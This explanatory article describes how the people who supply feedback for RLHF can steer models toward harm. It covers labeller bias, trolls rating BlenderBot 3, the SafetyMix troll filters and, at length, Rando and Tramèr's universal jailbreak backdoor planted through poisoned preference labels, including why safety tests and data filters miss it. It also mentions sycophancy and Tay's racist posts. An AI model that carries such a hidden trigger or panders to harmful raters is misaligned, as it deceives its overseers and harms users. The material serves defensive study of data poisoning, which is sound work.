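# Harmful goals among the people whose feedback trains AI models

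## How human feedback carries a person's goals into a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, trains AI models on people's judgements. People compare or score a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers that those people would rate highly. The method suits qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as tact. Most readers can tell which of two answers is more tactful, even though nobody has a formula for it.

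This also makes the outcome depend on who judges. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and its designer fixes the rule for that reward in advance. In RLHF, the human in the loop defines the objective and keeps refining it, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). That human may be a labeller, who is paid to compare or score answers; a user, who talks to a finished model and perhaps clicks thumbs up; a customer, who trains a hosted model further for its own purposes; or the operator, which runs the training and writes the labellers' instructions. If one of these feedback providers wants something harmful, they express it in the same form as everyone else, as a judgement on an answer.

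### From judgements to a trained model

RLHF begins with a model that has already learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how little such a model resembles an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other late-stage training, answered in two sentences.

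*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps that developers repeat: collecting human judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the main model against that reward model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For each prompt, a contractor read between four and nine answers and put them in order. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person.

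The second step turns the pairs into a score. A reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect such numbers with people's choices, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

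Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2.20 for A gives 90%. Read backwards, the formula makes the reward gap equal to the log odds of the preference:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the formula as a claim about what human values are.

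The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. A label therefore records which answer is better, not whether either is acceptable, and the reward model learns to favour one answer even when both are bad. The formula also has no term for who gave the label, so forty people's judgements are combined into a single scale.

In the third step the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. No person needs to judge anything at this point; OpenAI's 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT carried no human labels. The reward model extends the labellers' preferences, good or bad, to answers that they never saw. Because its scores are reliable only near the kind of answer it learned from, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting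 model. They maximise

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of the drift between them and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

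Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the reward can move the model from where it began.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used that form to drop the separate reward model. They solved the equation for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gave them a loss that applies directly to the language model. Training with this method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this makes training simpler and steadier. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, so a label that contradicts the rest of the data gets extra weight, whether it comes from an expert correcting an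 error or from a vandal. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs with good-or-bad verdicts on single answers, which is what a thumbs-up button collects. Examples that lie very far from the model's current ranking have almost no effect on KTO, which gives some protection against mislabelled data but can also cause a valuable correction to be ignored.

### What each person controls

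The harm that a feedback provider can do depends on which parts of this process that person controls.

| Feedback provider | Prompts | Judgements | Instructions and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Sometimes, if the job includes writing prompts or chatting with the model | Yes, on the answers assigned to that labeller | No |
| User | Yes, in the user's own conversations | Only if the operator trains on ratings | No |
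| Customer | Yes, in its own training data | Yes, through its own examples, preferences or scoring rules | In part, within the limits of the operator's service |
| Operator | Selects and filters them | Chooses the labellers and can discard their labels | Yes |

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected prompts from people who tried its models on a web page called the Playground, taking no more than 200 from any one account. Labellers wrote more prompts and ranked the answers. OpenAI picked the labellers with a screening test, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

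Those instructions also set goals for the labellers. When a user's request was potentially harmful, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore favour an answer during training and mark it down in the evaluation without changing their own views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

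A labeller who also writes the prompts has more influence over the model than one who only ranks responses. In work Anthropic published in 2022, for instance, labellers held open-ended conversations with the model, so one person could both choose the questions and judge the answers.

### The threat of misaligned evaluators

Casper and colleagues write that humans "can pursue harmful goals, either innocently or maliciously", and they divide this problem into three parts.

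The operator may pick an unrepresentative group of labellers. Researchers found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. The cause remained unclear, but OpenAI had selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. About half of its labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of the labellers were white. Labellers' shared habits of judgement can end up in a model that serves everybody else even if none of them means any harm.

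Some labellers hold harmful opinions, and a model can learn to pander to those opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. An individual may also poison the data by adding deliberately misleading examples or labels. A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues gives the example of a labeller who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, which plants a backdoor that stays hidden until someone uses the phrase. They could not say how feasible this was, but reasoned from successful attacks on instruction tuning, a related method in which the model imitates example answers. Very few poisoned examples had been enough in those attacks.

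They class all three parts as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with them. A "fundamental" problem would need some other method, though they admit that the distinction isn't sharp. They recommend better selection and training of evaluators to address unrepresentative groups and harmful opinions, and better selection and quality checks to address poisoning.

This judgement seems fair for hired labellers, but its scope is limited because each remedy is something an operator does to a labeller. Members of the public who rate a chatbot are not selected, and Casper and colleagues warn in the same survey that costs will push companies towards free data from their own users. An operator's screening also cannot correct the operator's own goals. Even careful selection faces a problem that Casper and colleagues class as fundamental, which is that a single reward model cannot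 represent a diverse society. Current techniques treat disagreement among labellers as noise, so the majority view prevails however well the operator chooses the panel.

### Wrong goals, careless mistakes and hard tasks

Many bad labels come from people with good goals. Labellers get tired, and many earn a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to rush. A careless labeller would usually correct the label on a second look, and independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper that popularised the present form of RLHF, allows for such mistakes in its reward fitting by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This assumption does not account for a rater who errs in the same direction every time.

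Other tasks are too hard even for an attentive labeller. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite in their survey, people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. More care does not help much with such tasks, and Casper and colleagues classify this problem as fundamental.

A person with a harmful goal may understand both answers and still prefer the worse one, so a second look would not change the label. Better tools could even increase the damage, since a careful and well-informed attacker chooses more effective examples. An observer can hardly tell from the label alone whether a mistake or a harmful goal produced it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single dissenting label is weak evidence of either.

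Wrong goals also differ in the intention behind them. Innocent harm is feedback that pushes a model towards harm without the person intending it, as when a labeller who believes in beating children prefers parenting advice that recommends it. Malicious feedback is meant to cause harm, as when a labeller gives high ratings to working instructions for making a poison so that the model will provide them. Strategic feedback misstates a person's preferences to pull the model towards what they want, whether or not they intend harm. For example, someone who mildly prefers short answers but expects colleagues to favour long ones might give every long answer one point out of seven instead of an honest five.

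The remedy depends on the labeller's motive. Training labellers may change the mind of one who believes in beating children, but it would teach someone who wants to poison the data what the quality checks detect. A labeller who exaggerates has no reason to continue once exaggerating no longer benefits them.

### How far honest votes dilute bad ones

A small calculation shows how much protection numbers give. Suppose that honest labellers prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and that a share $q$ of all labels comes from people who always choose B. The learned preference for A is then

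$$P = 0.9\,(1 - q)$$

Without attackers, the reward gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If attackers supply 10% of the labels, $P$ falls to 81% and the gap shrinks to $\ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45$. Answer A still scores higher, and B overtakes it only when $0.9(1-q)$ drops below one half, which happens when $q$ exceeds 44%.

Careless labellers do less damage than the same number of labellers with harmful goals. If 10% of the labels were chosen by coin toss, A would win 86% of the comparisons, for a gap of 1.82. A would remain the favourite unless every label were chosen that way.

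The 44% figure holds only if honest people largely agree. If they split 60 to 40, attackers need only a little over one label in six to reverse the result, and if they split 55 to 45, about one in eleven. Dilution therefore protects questions with an obvious answer better than contested ones, where a small organised group might also be harder to notice.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that even when the reward gap is positive, the optimal DPO model can still favour the minority's answer if the starting model favoured it strongly enough. With $\beta$ at 1, the starting model in this example would have to favour B by more than 9 to 1 for B to stay ahead after training on the honest labels. If attackers supply 10% of the labels, a little over 4 to 1 is enough. With $\beta$ at 0.1, those thresholds rise to billions to one and millions to one, so the starting preference matters only when the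 vote is close. When $q$ is 40%, for example, most labels still favour A, but a starting preference of about 5 to 1 would keep B ahead. KTO's default update, by contrast, moves the model towards the majority's answer.

This arithmetic assumes that honest labellers and attackers judge the same pair. But preference data covers many prompts, about 33,000 in the case of InstructGPT's reward model. An attacker might label 33 of them, all on one obscure subject that no other labeller covers. That person would supply 0.1% of the data but all the evidence on that subject, where $q$ would be 1 and the learned preference for A would be zero. The honest majority could help only through whatever the reward model carries over from other subjects. An attacker who plants a backdoor exploits this, because honest labellers have no reason to use the trigger phrase.

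To test how much reward models depend on who labels their data, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unfamiliar labellers and 72.4% on the familiar ones, which suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that labellers share. However, the test only covered new people, all hired by OpenAI for the same job. It offers little reassurance about a rare kind of prompt that only one person ever labelled, because honest labels dilute bad ones only when both judge similar things.

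### Human preferences in the training of 2026

Human labels are now one of several influences on a frontier model. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the name for everything that follows the initial training on text. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, for instance of a sum or a piece of code, replaces human judgement. A labeller with a harmful goal has little influence over the result of such a check. Lambert says human preferences remain central to style and to subtle qualities that are hard to quantify, so such a labeller could still influence tone, tact and what counts as good advice.

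Even the preference labels need not come from people. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and task verifiers as sources, along with human annotators and expert raters. Using a model as the judge avoids labels spoiled by a worker's boredom or resentment, but human goals still influence training. As Casper and colleagues point out, the model learned from human data, and people write the prompts that guide its judgments. In three studies they cite, AI judges disagreed with humans up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Where AI feedback replaces hired labellers, influence shifts from many contractors to the few people who write the judging model's instructions.

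## Trolls who rate a public chatbot: BlenderBot 3

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after hostile users had steered it into posting racist and inflammatory messages. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". Tay's replies drew on what people wrote to it. Microsoft did not train it by RLHF, which took its present form only in the following years, so no reward model learned from users' ratings. Tay still showed later developers that some members of the public will try to corrupt a chatbot.

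In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States and let them rate any message with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, users could select a reason from a menu, such as that the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude or spam. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a plan to retrain the model on this feedback in large batches. Tay had learned continuously, but retraining in batches gave Meta time to look for hostile ratings before they affected the model.

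Most messages received no rating. In early figures for the full-size model, users liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3.0%. Over roughly the first three months, 31% of users left at least one rating.

### What disagreement shows about intent

To see whether the public rated sensibly, Shuster and colleagues showed crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, some of the rated messages from a smaller version of the model. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

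The remaining 30% and 21% don't measure how much trolling there was, because three crowdworkers judged each message and a single dislike counted as a dislike from the whole panel. Suppose that every liked message was good and that each crowdworker, judging independently, still disliked 11% of good messages. All three would then approve only $0.89^3$, or 70%, of the liked messages, with no troll involved. The same rule makes users' dislikes look more reliable than they were, because one fussy crowdworker is enough to confirm a malicious thumbs down.

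Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later checked a larger sample by majority vote. This time crowdworkers called 90% of the liked messages good, but also about half of the disliked ones, when each reason for disliking is weighted by how often it was given. They also called 82.5% of unrated messages good, so Meta learned little from a like. Dislikes were more informative, but crowdworkers often disagreed with them.

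Neither check can reveal a motive, and Shuster and colleagues left open whether adversarial users caused the disagreement. Xu and colleagues came closer to an answer by separating out hostile conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier, a model that detects offensive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 26% of conversations met that test, or 47% with a 1% threshold. Even in the adversarial group, crowdworkers rated 81% of liked messages good, compared with 77% of unrated ones, so a like was still some evidence of a good message. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was probably genuine. Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly, and the classifier would not have flagged a polite user who rates dishonestly.

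*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chatbot conversations, in which users expressed approval in their own words. The user messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users may have been pleased that the model went along with a toxic request, but the difference was too small to be strong evidence of this.

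### Six kinds of simulated troll

Testing whether a filter catches trolls requires data in which the trolls are already known. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a test, called SafetyMix, as a companion to BlenderBot 3. Each simulated user submits about ten short texts and labels each one safe or unsafe, rather than rating a chatbot's answers. A small language model learns from these labels to recognise unsafe text.

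The texts came from an existing set of 30,000. Half were ordinary, and crowdworkers wrote the other half to be hard to classify. A difficult unsafe text might contain no swear words and be offensive only because of its meaning. Honest users, whom Ju and colleagues call helpers, submit ordinary texts with correct labels. There are six types of troll.

| Type | Texts submitted | Labels |
|---|---|---|
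| Standard troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% chosen at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

Standard and master trolls do the most damage because most of their labels are wrong. A lazy troll labels at random, so about half of its labels are correct by chance. A safe troll labels every safe text correctly and mislabels only unsafe ones, while an unsafe troll labels safe texts as unsafe. A gaslight troll labels only unsafe texts and calls them all safe, so all of its labels are false.

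### How the filters work

In each experiment, half the users were trolls of one type and the training set held only 200 texts. The filters all begin with the same cross-check. Ju and colleagues split the training data into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. A user's label is suspicious if it differs from the prediction.

The simplest filter deletes each suspicious example and trains a new model on what remains. A variant reverses the label instead of deleting it.

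Whole-user removal measures the fraction of a user's labels that the predictions contradict. If that fraction exceeds a chosen threshold, the filter discards everything from that user, including any correct labels. The combined filter does the same, then deletes single suspicious examples from the remaining users' data.

A softer filter, Per-User Robust Removal or PURR, scores each example by combining two kinds of evidence:

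$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-check gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. PURR deletes examples whose score is too low. For example, if the cross-check gives a label a probability of 0.55 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the score is 0.70 when the user's other labels average 0.85 and about 0.43 when they average 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, PURR would keep the label in the first case and delete it in the second.

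Ju and colleagues tested the resulting models on 1,000 correctly labelled texts, weighting safe and unsafe texts equally, so guessing would give a 50% error rate. The last row of the table gives the result for a perfect filter that is given the trolls' identities.

| Error rate after training | No trolls | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
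| Delete single examples | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combined filter | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect filter | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

### Why a user's whole record helps

One odd label is weak evidence that a user is a troll, but several from the same user are stronger. Suppose the cross-check is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. It will contradict 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a standard troll's. A filter that deletes every contradicted example therefore loses a fifth of the helpers' examples and lets through about a third of the trolls'. If each user gives ten labels, the operator can instead remove anyone the cross-check contradicts at least five times. That rule would catch 94% of the trolls and remove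 only 3% of the helpers.

However, removing whole users did worse on its own than deleting single examples against standard, master and lazy trolls. It throws away a part-time troll's good labels and keeps the bad labels of anyone below the threshold. The combined filter did best because it used each person's record to find the worst offenders, then checked everyone else's examples one by one.

Even the combined filter deleted many good examples. Against standard trolls, it found 83% of the troll examples, but these made up only 54% of what it deleted. The model still improved, because losing good examples hurt it less than learning from bad ones.

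No filter worked against gaslight trolls. The cross-check learns from the same data it is meant to clean, and in this setting nobody supplies a correct label for a difficult unsafe text. The model therefore learns to label such texts safe, as the trolls do. Deleting single examples caught just 12% of the troll examples and raised the error to 31%, from 21% with no filtering. Ju and colleagues suspected that the one-sided labels and the lack of correct counterexamples were the cause. That doesn't fully explain why removing whole users found 63% of the troll examples with no false alarms but still ended with an error of 38%.

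A gaslight troll also resembles a real attacker more closely than someone who reverses labels at random does, because a person who wants a chatbot to produce veiled insults is most likely to succeed where there are no honest labels to counteract theirs.

Ju and colleagues also tried PURR on 527 real messages sent to BlenderBot 3, and it picked out bad messages better than a filter that looked at one message at a time. This confirms that people who write one offensive message tend to write more. The test provides little evidence about dishonest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it included no user ratings.

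### Training on the public's ratings

In 2023 Xu and colleagues used the public's feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first compared reward models trained on labels from different sources.

| Training labels | Accuracy on good or bad | Accuracy on safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Public ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Public ratings, after removing suspicious users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
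| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered public ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |

Removing suspicious users improved results by 1.3 percentage points on quality and hardly at all on safety. Crowdworkers' labels helped far more, although there were only about 23,000 of them, compared with 94,000 public ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers because the quality test used messages on which three annotators agreed. The small gain from filtering fits the earlier finding that much of the feedback was genuine. If few ratings are malicious, a troll filter has little to remove, and what remains is mostly honest disagreement and noise.

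For the final model, Xu and colleagues combined public ratings, crowdworkers' labels and existing safety data into one reward model, which they used to classify the chatbot's messages as good or bad. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used Cringe loss, which lowers the probability of bad messages, alongside ordinary training, which raises the probability of good ones. They also discarded positive examples from users who had produced unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, up from 85.3% for its predecessor.

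The BlenderBot 3 results show that a company can improve a chatbot with data from a public that includes many hostile users, but not that removing those users caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues did not train a second full-size model without the user filter, and much of the reward model's accuracy came from labels that trolls could not affect.

### New accounts, few ratings and honest minorities

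The filters rely on each user's record of labels, and most members of the public leave a short one. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, conversations with any ratings had about two and a half on average, while SafetyMix gives each user about ten labels. With only two labels and the same 80% cross-check, an operator who wants to spare honest users can remove only those whose labels both look wrong. That would still remove 4% of helpers, and it would catch only 46% of standard trolls.

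A troll can shorten the record further by opening new accounts. If the filter counts votes from new accounts, the troll gets a few votes through with each one, and if it ignores them, it also loses the votes of the many honest people who rate once and leave. A patient troll can also hide among honest users by voting truthfully on most subjects and falsely on one. SafetyMix tests none of these tactics, and its filters lack the mathematical guarantee that some robust methods for combining feedback provide.

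Publicity can also change the mix of users. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer adversarial conversations in a small trial before launch than after news coverage and social media posts drew attention to the bot. A threshold tuned before such publicity may therefore be wrong afterward.

The most serious drawback of whole-user removal is that it can exclude honest people with unusual views. Every text in SafetyMix has a correct label, so disagreement means error, but ratings of a chatbot often have no correct answer. Someone who finds a common joke demeaning, or who speaks a dialect that the model handles badly, may repeatedly disagree with the majority. The cross-check can't distinguish that person's record from a troll's, and whole-user removal would discard their ratings on every other subject too. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in monitoring paid annotators, who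 differ from one another and whose work has no true label to check against.

### Newer ways to decide whose feedback to trust

Recent work on paid annotators weights feedback instead of removing it. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) first guess the preferred answer in each pair and estimate how often each annotator votes for it. They use those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat the process until the results stabilize. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training.

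This method assumes that every pair has a hidden "true" preference, although Huang and colleagues say they do not mean a single objectively correct answer. An annotator who regularly votes against the consensus gets a low score, and their votes can even count as evidence for the answer they rejected. This helps against trolls who flip labels, but it would turn an honest dissenter's vote into support for the majority. The method also needs several people to judge the same pair, whereas a chatbot user usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen.

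*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether they give the same judgement at different times, under different wordings and with the answers in a different order. People with unusual but stable views would keep their influence, which seems fairer to minorities. But this is a poor way to detect trolls, because a safe troll who approves of everything is perfectly consistent.

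Meta handled the ratings of its later assistant, Meta AI, differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, a heart that users attached to about 0.1% of messages. They called user feedback "occasionally adversarial" but kept the adversarial examples, after filtering out feedback that penalised justified refusals had brought only marginal gains. Instead, they gave the Love score a limited weight alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements.

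Limiting the weight of all public feedback doesn't require user histories, so it works equally well against new accounts and doesn't single out minorities. However, both versions that Han and colleagues trained on Love reactions scored worse on safety than the version trained without them, and the safety reward can restrain only the kinds of harm that its annotators labelled.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model evaluates each user comment separately and decides whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the filter drops the comment as a personal preference, without judging the user or treating the comment as dishonest. A troll's false correction could still pass, because a factual correction would apply to everyone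 if it were true, and the filter would have to detect that this one was false.

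## A hired labeller who plants a hidden trigger

A hired labeller has more influence than a member of the public who leaves a few votes, because one labeller may supply hundreds or thousands of labels and, on some projects, also write the prompts. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested how much damage a labeller with both jobs could do.

Rando and Tramèr consider a labeller who wants to plant a backdoor. The finished model should refuse harmful requests as usual, but comply with any of them when the prompt contains a secret string of characters, called the trigger. Unlike a troll who teaches a chatbot to be rude for everyone to see, this labeller wants the model to look safe to anyone who doesn't know the trigger, including the company that trained it. Most earlier backdoors in language models had narrow effects, such as negative remarks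 about one chosen company. Rando and Tramèr call theirs universal because a single trigger is meant to make the model comply with every kind of harmful request.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The setting follows the procedure Anthropic described in 2022. A labeller writes a prompt that might provoke harmful behaviour, the model produces two answers, and the labeller marks the more harmless one. The attacker adds the trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better.

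The attacker can only choose between two answers, not write them. During reinforcement learning, the attacker cannot judge answers at all, because the reward model scores them. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers gives an attacker more direct control, since a poisoned example contains the exact text the model learns to imitate.

The attacker benefits because nobody checks the labels for sabotage and because the operator reuses the labellers' prompts, triggers included, during reinforcement learning. If the operator used fresh prompts at that stage, the model would never train on a prompt that contains the trigger. The attack also relies on one person both writing prompts and ranking answers, which an operator could prevent by dividing the work.

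Collecting such data is expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by editing a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which labellers had judged harmlessness. They picked some comparisons at random, added the trigger and reversed the labels. The poison share is the fraction of comparisons they changed, so 0.5% means 212 comparisons and 5% means about 2,100. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

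### One reward model, two opposite rankings

The attack first has to change the reward model. If $p$ is a harmful prompt and $t$ is the trigger, a successfully poisoned reward model satisfies both of these inequalities:

$$r(p,\ \text{safe answer}) \;>\; r(p,\ \text{harmful answer})$$

$$r(p+t,\ \text{safe answer}) \;<\; r(p+t,\ \text{harmful answer})$$

The model learns the first inequality from honest labels and the second from the attacker's. These labels hardly conflict, because prompts with the trigger, like prompts about the obscure subject in the first section, receive no honest labels.

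Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy as the percentage of test pairs in which the safe answer scored higher than the harmful one.

| Poison share | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
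| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the effect of 0.5% poisoning as a fall from 75% to 44%, close to the average for the two sizes. Its results section gives the lower figure as about 40%.

Random guessing would score 50%. If a reward model was right 74% of the time without the trigger and the trigger reversed every ranking, it would score 26% with the trigger. Both reward models came close to that complete reversal when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to take them more than halfway there.

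More poisoned data also made the reward models more confident in their reversed rankings. They came to strongly favour the harmful answer on the pairs where they had most strongly favoured the safe one. The attacker gained little by choosing which comparisons to poison. Poisoning the most harmful conversations, or only those on one topic such as murder, gave results similar to choosing at random. The choice of trigger also mattered little, as Rando and Tramèr tried seven, including a single character, and all worked on the reward model.

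### Why the finished model is harder to poison

Rando and Tramèr tested the finished models on 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring so that any difference in scores came from the answers alone. The backdoor appeared in both the 7B and the 13B model once the poison share reached 5%, ten times the share that had been enough to mislead the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%.

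The main obstacle is that the model writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. A poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the model produces one, and earlier training on harmless conversations makes that rare. At a poison share of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, so training has few chances to reinforce harmful answers when the trigger is present.

The size of the gap in reward matters as well as the ranking. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to 1% of triggered prompts, and $\beta$, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1. If the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers 0.3 higher than safe ones, then under the formula in the first section, the best possible model gives harmful answers to 17% of triggered prompts. If the gap is 1, it gives them to more than 99%. A reward model can therefore rank most triggered pairs the wrong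 way round and still have little effect if the scores in each pair are close. Actual training may also stop well short of the best possible model.

Another explanation, suggested by Rando and Tramèr, is that RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels because honest annotators often disagree, and this tolerance might also protect it against malicious labels. That doesn't fit their results very well, because the labels enter the process through the reward model, which was the easy part to poison.

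Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to implant the backdoor when the model went through the prompts twice instead of once, though the effect was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when the attacker concentrated on the most harmful conversations about murder, but the backdoor then worked mainly on that topic.

Reinforcement learning also makes a successful backdoor more powerful, although it requires more poisoned data from the attacker. Rando and Tramèr found that the trigger elicited harmful responses to new prompts and topics after reinforcement learning, but not when they used the same poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning alone, with poison shares of 5% and 10%.

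Rando and Tramèr think that a 5% share might be impractical. That depends on how many people share the work. If a team of 40, the size of the one that trained InstructGPT, divides the work equally, each labeller supplies 2.5% of the data, so two accomplices could supply 5%. With a thousand labellers, it would take fifty. Fewer might be enough in practice, because a fast worker who takes on extra tasks can supply much more than an average share.

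### Why ordinary tests miss the backdoor

A standard safety test sends a model harmful prompts and checks whether it refuses. A poisoned model passes unless a prompt contains the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the reward models remained about as accurate on prompts without the trigger even when 10% of the data was poisoned, and the finished models' average harmlessness on those prompts also stayed about the same.

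Some side effects might still have alerted a careful tester. In several sample conversations, the models trained on 10% poisoned data replied to harmful requests with only an ellipsis when the trigger was absent. These replies are safe but strange, and a person reading them would notice this sooner than an automatic score would reveal it. Rando and Tramèr warn that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced odd text, so the ellipses may have had little to do with the attack.

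Finding the poisoned examples in the training data is also difficult. A filter cannot delete every harmful prompt, because the operator pays labellers to write them. Even a clean reward model failed to match about 27% of the human labels in the test set. If the same fraction of the 42,500 training comparisons were mismatched, an inspector would have roughly 11,500 labels to examine. If the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the training comparisons, those 212 would make up less than 2% of the labels to examine.

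Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried three kinds of automatic filter developed mainly for image recognition. One flags training examples that stand apart in the model's internal representation, another flags examples that push the model in unusual directions during training, and the third flags examples that are hard for the model to learn. None separated poisoned pairs from clean ones well enough to be useful. Removing the examples that were easiest to learn caught about 60% of one carefully selected type of poison but mostly missed poison placed at random.

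### A competition to find the triggers

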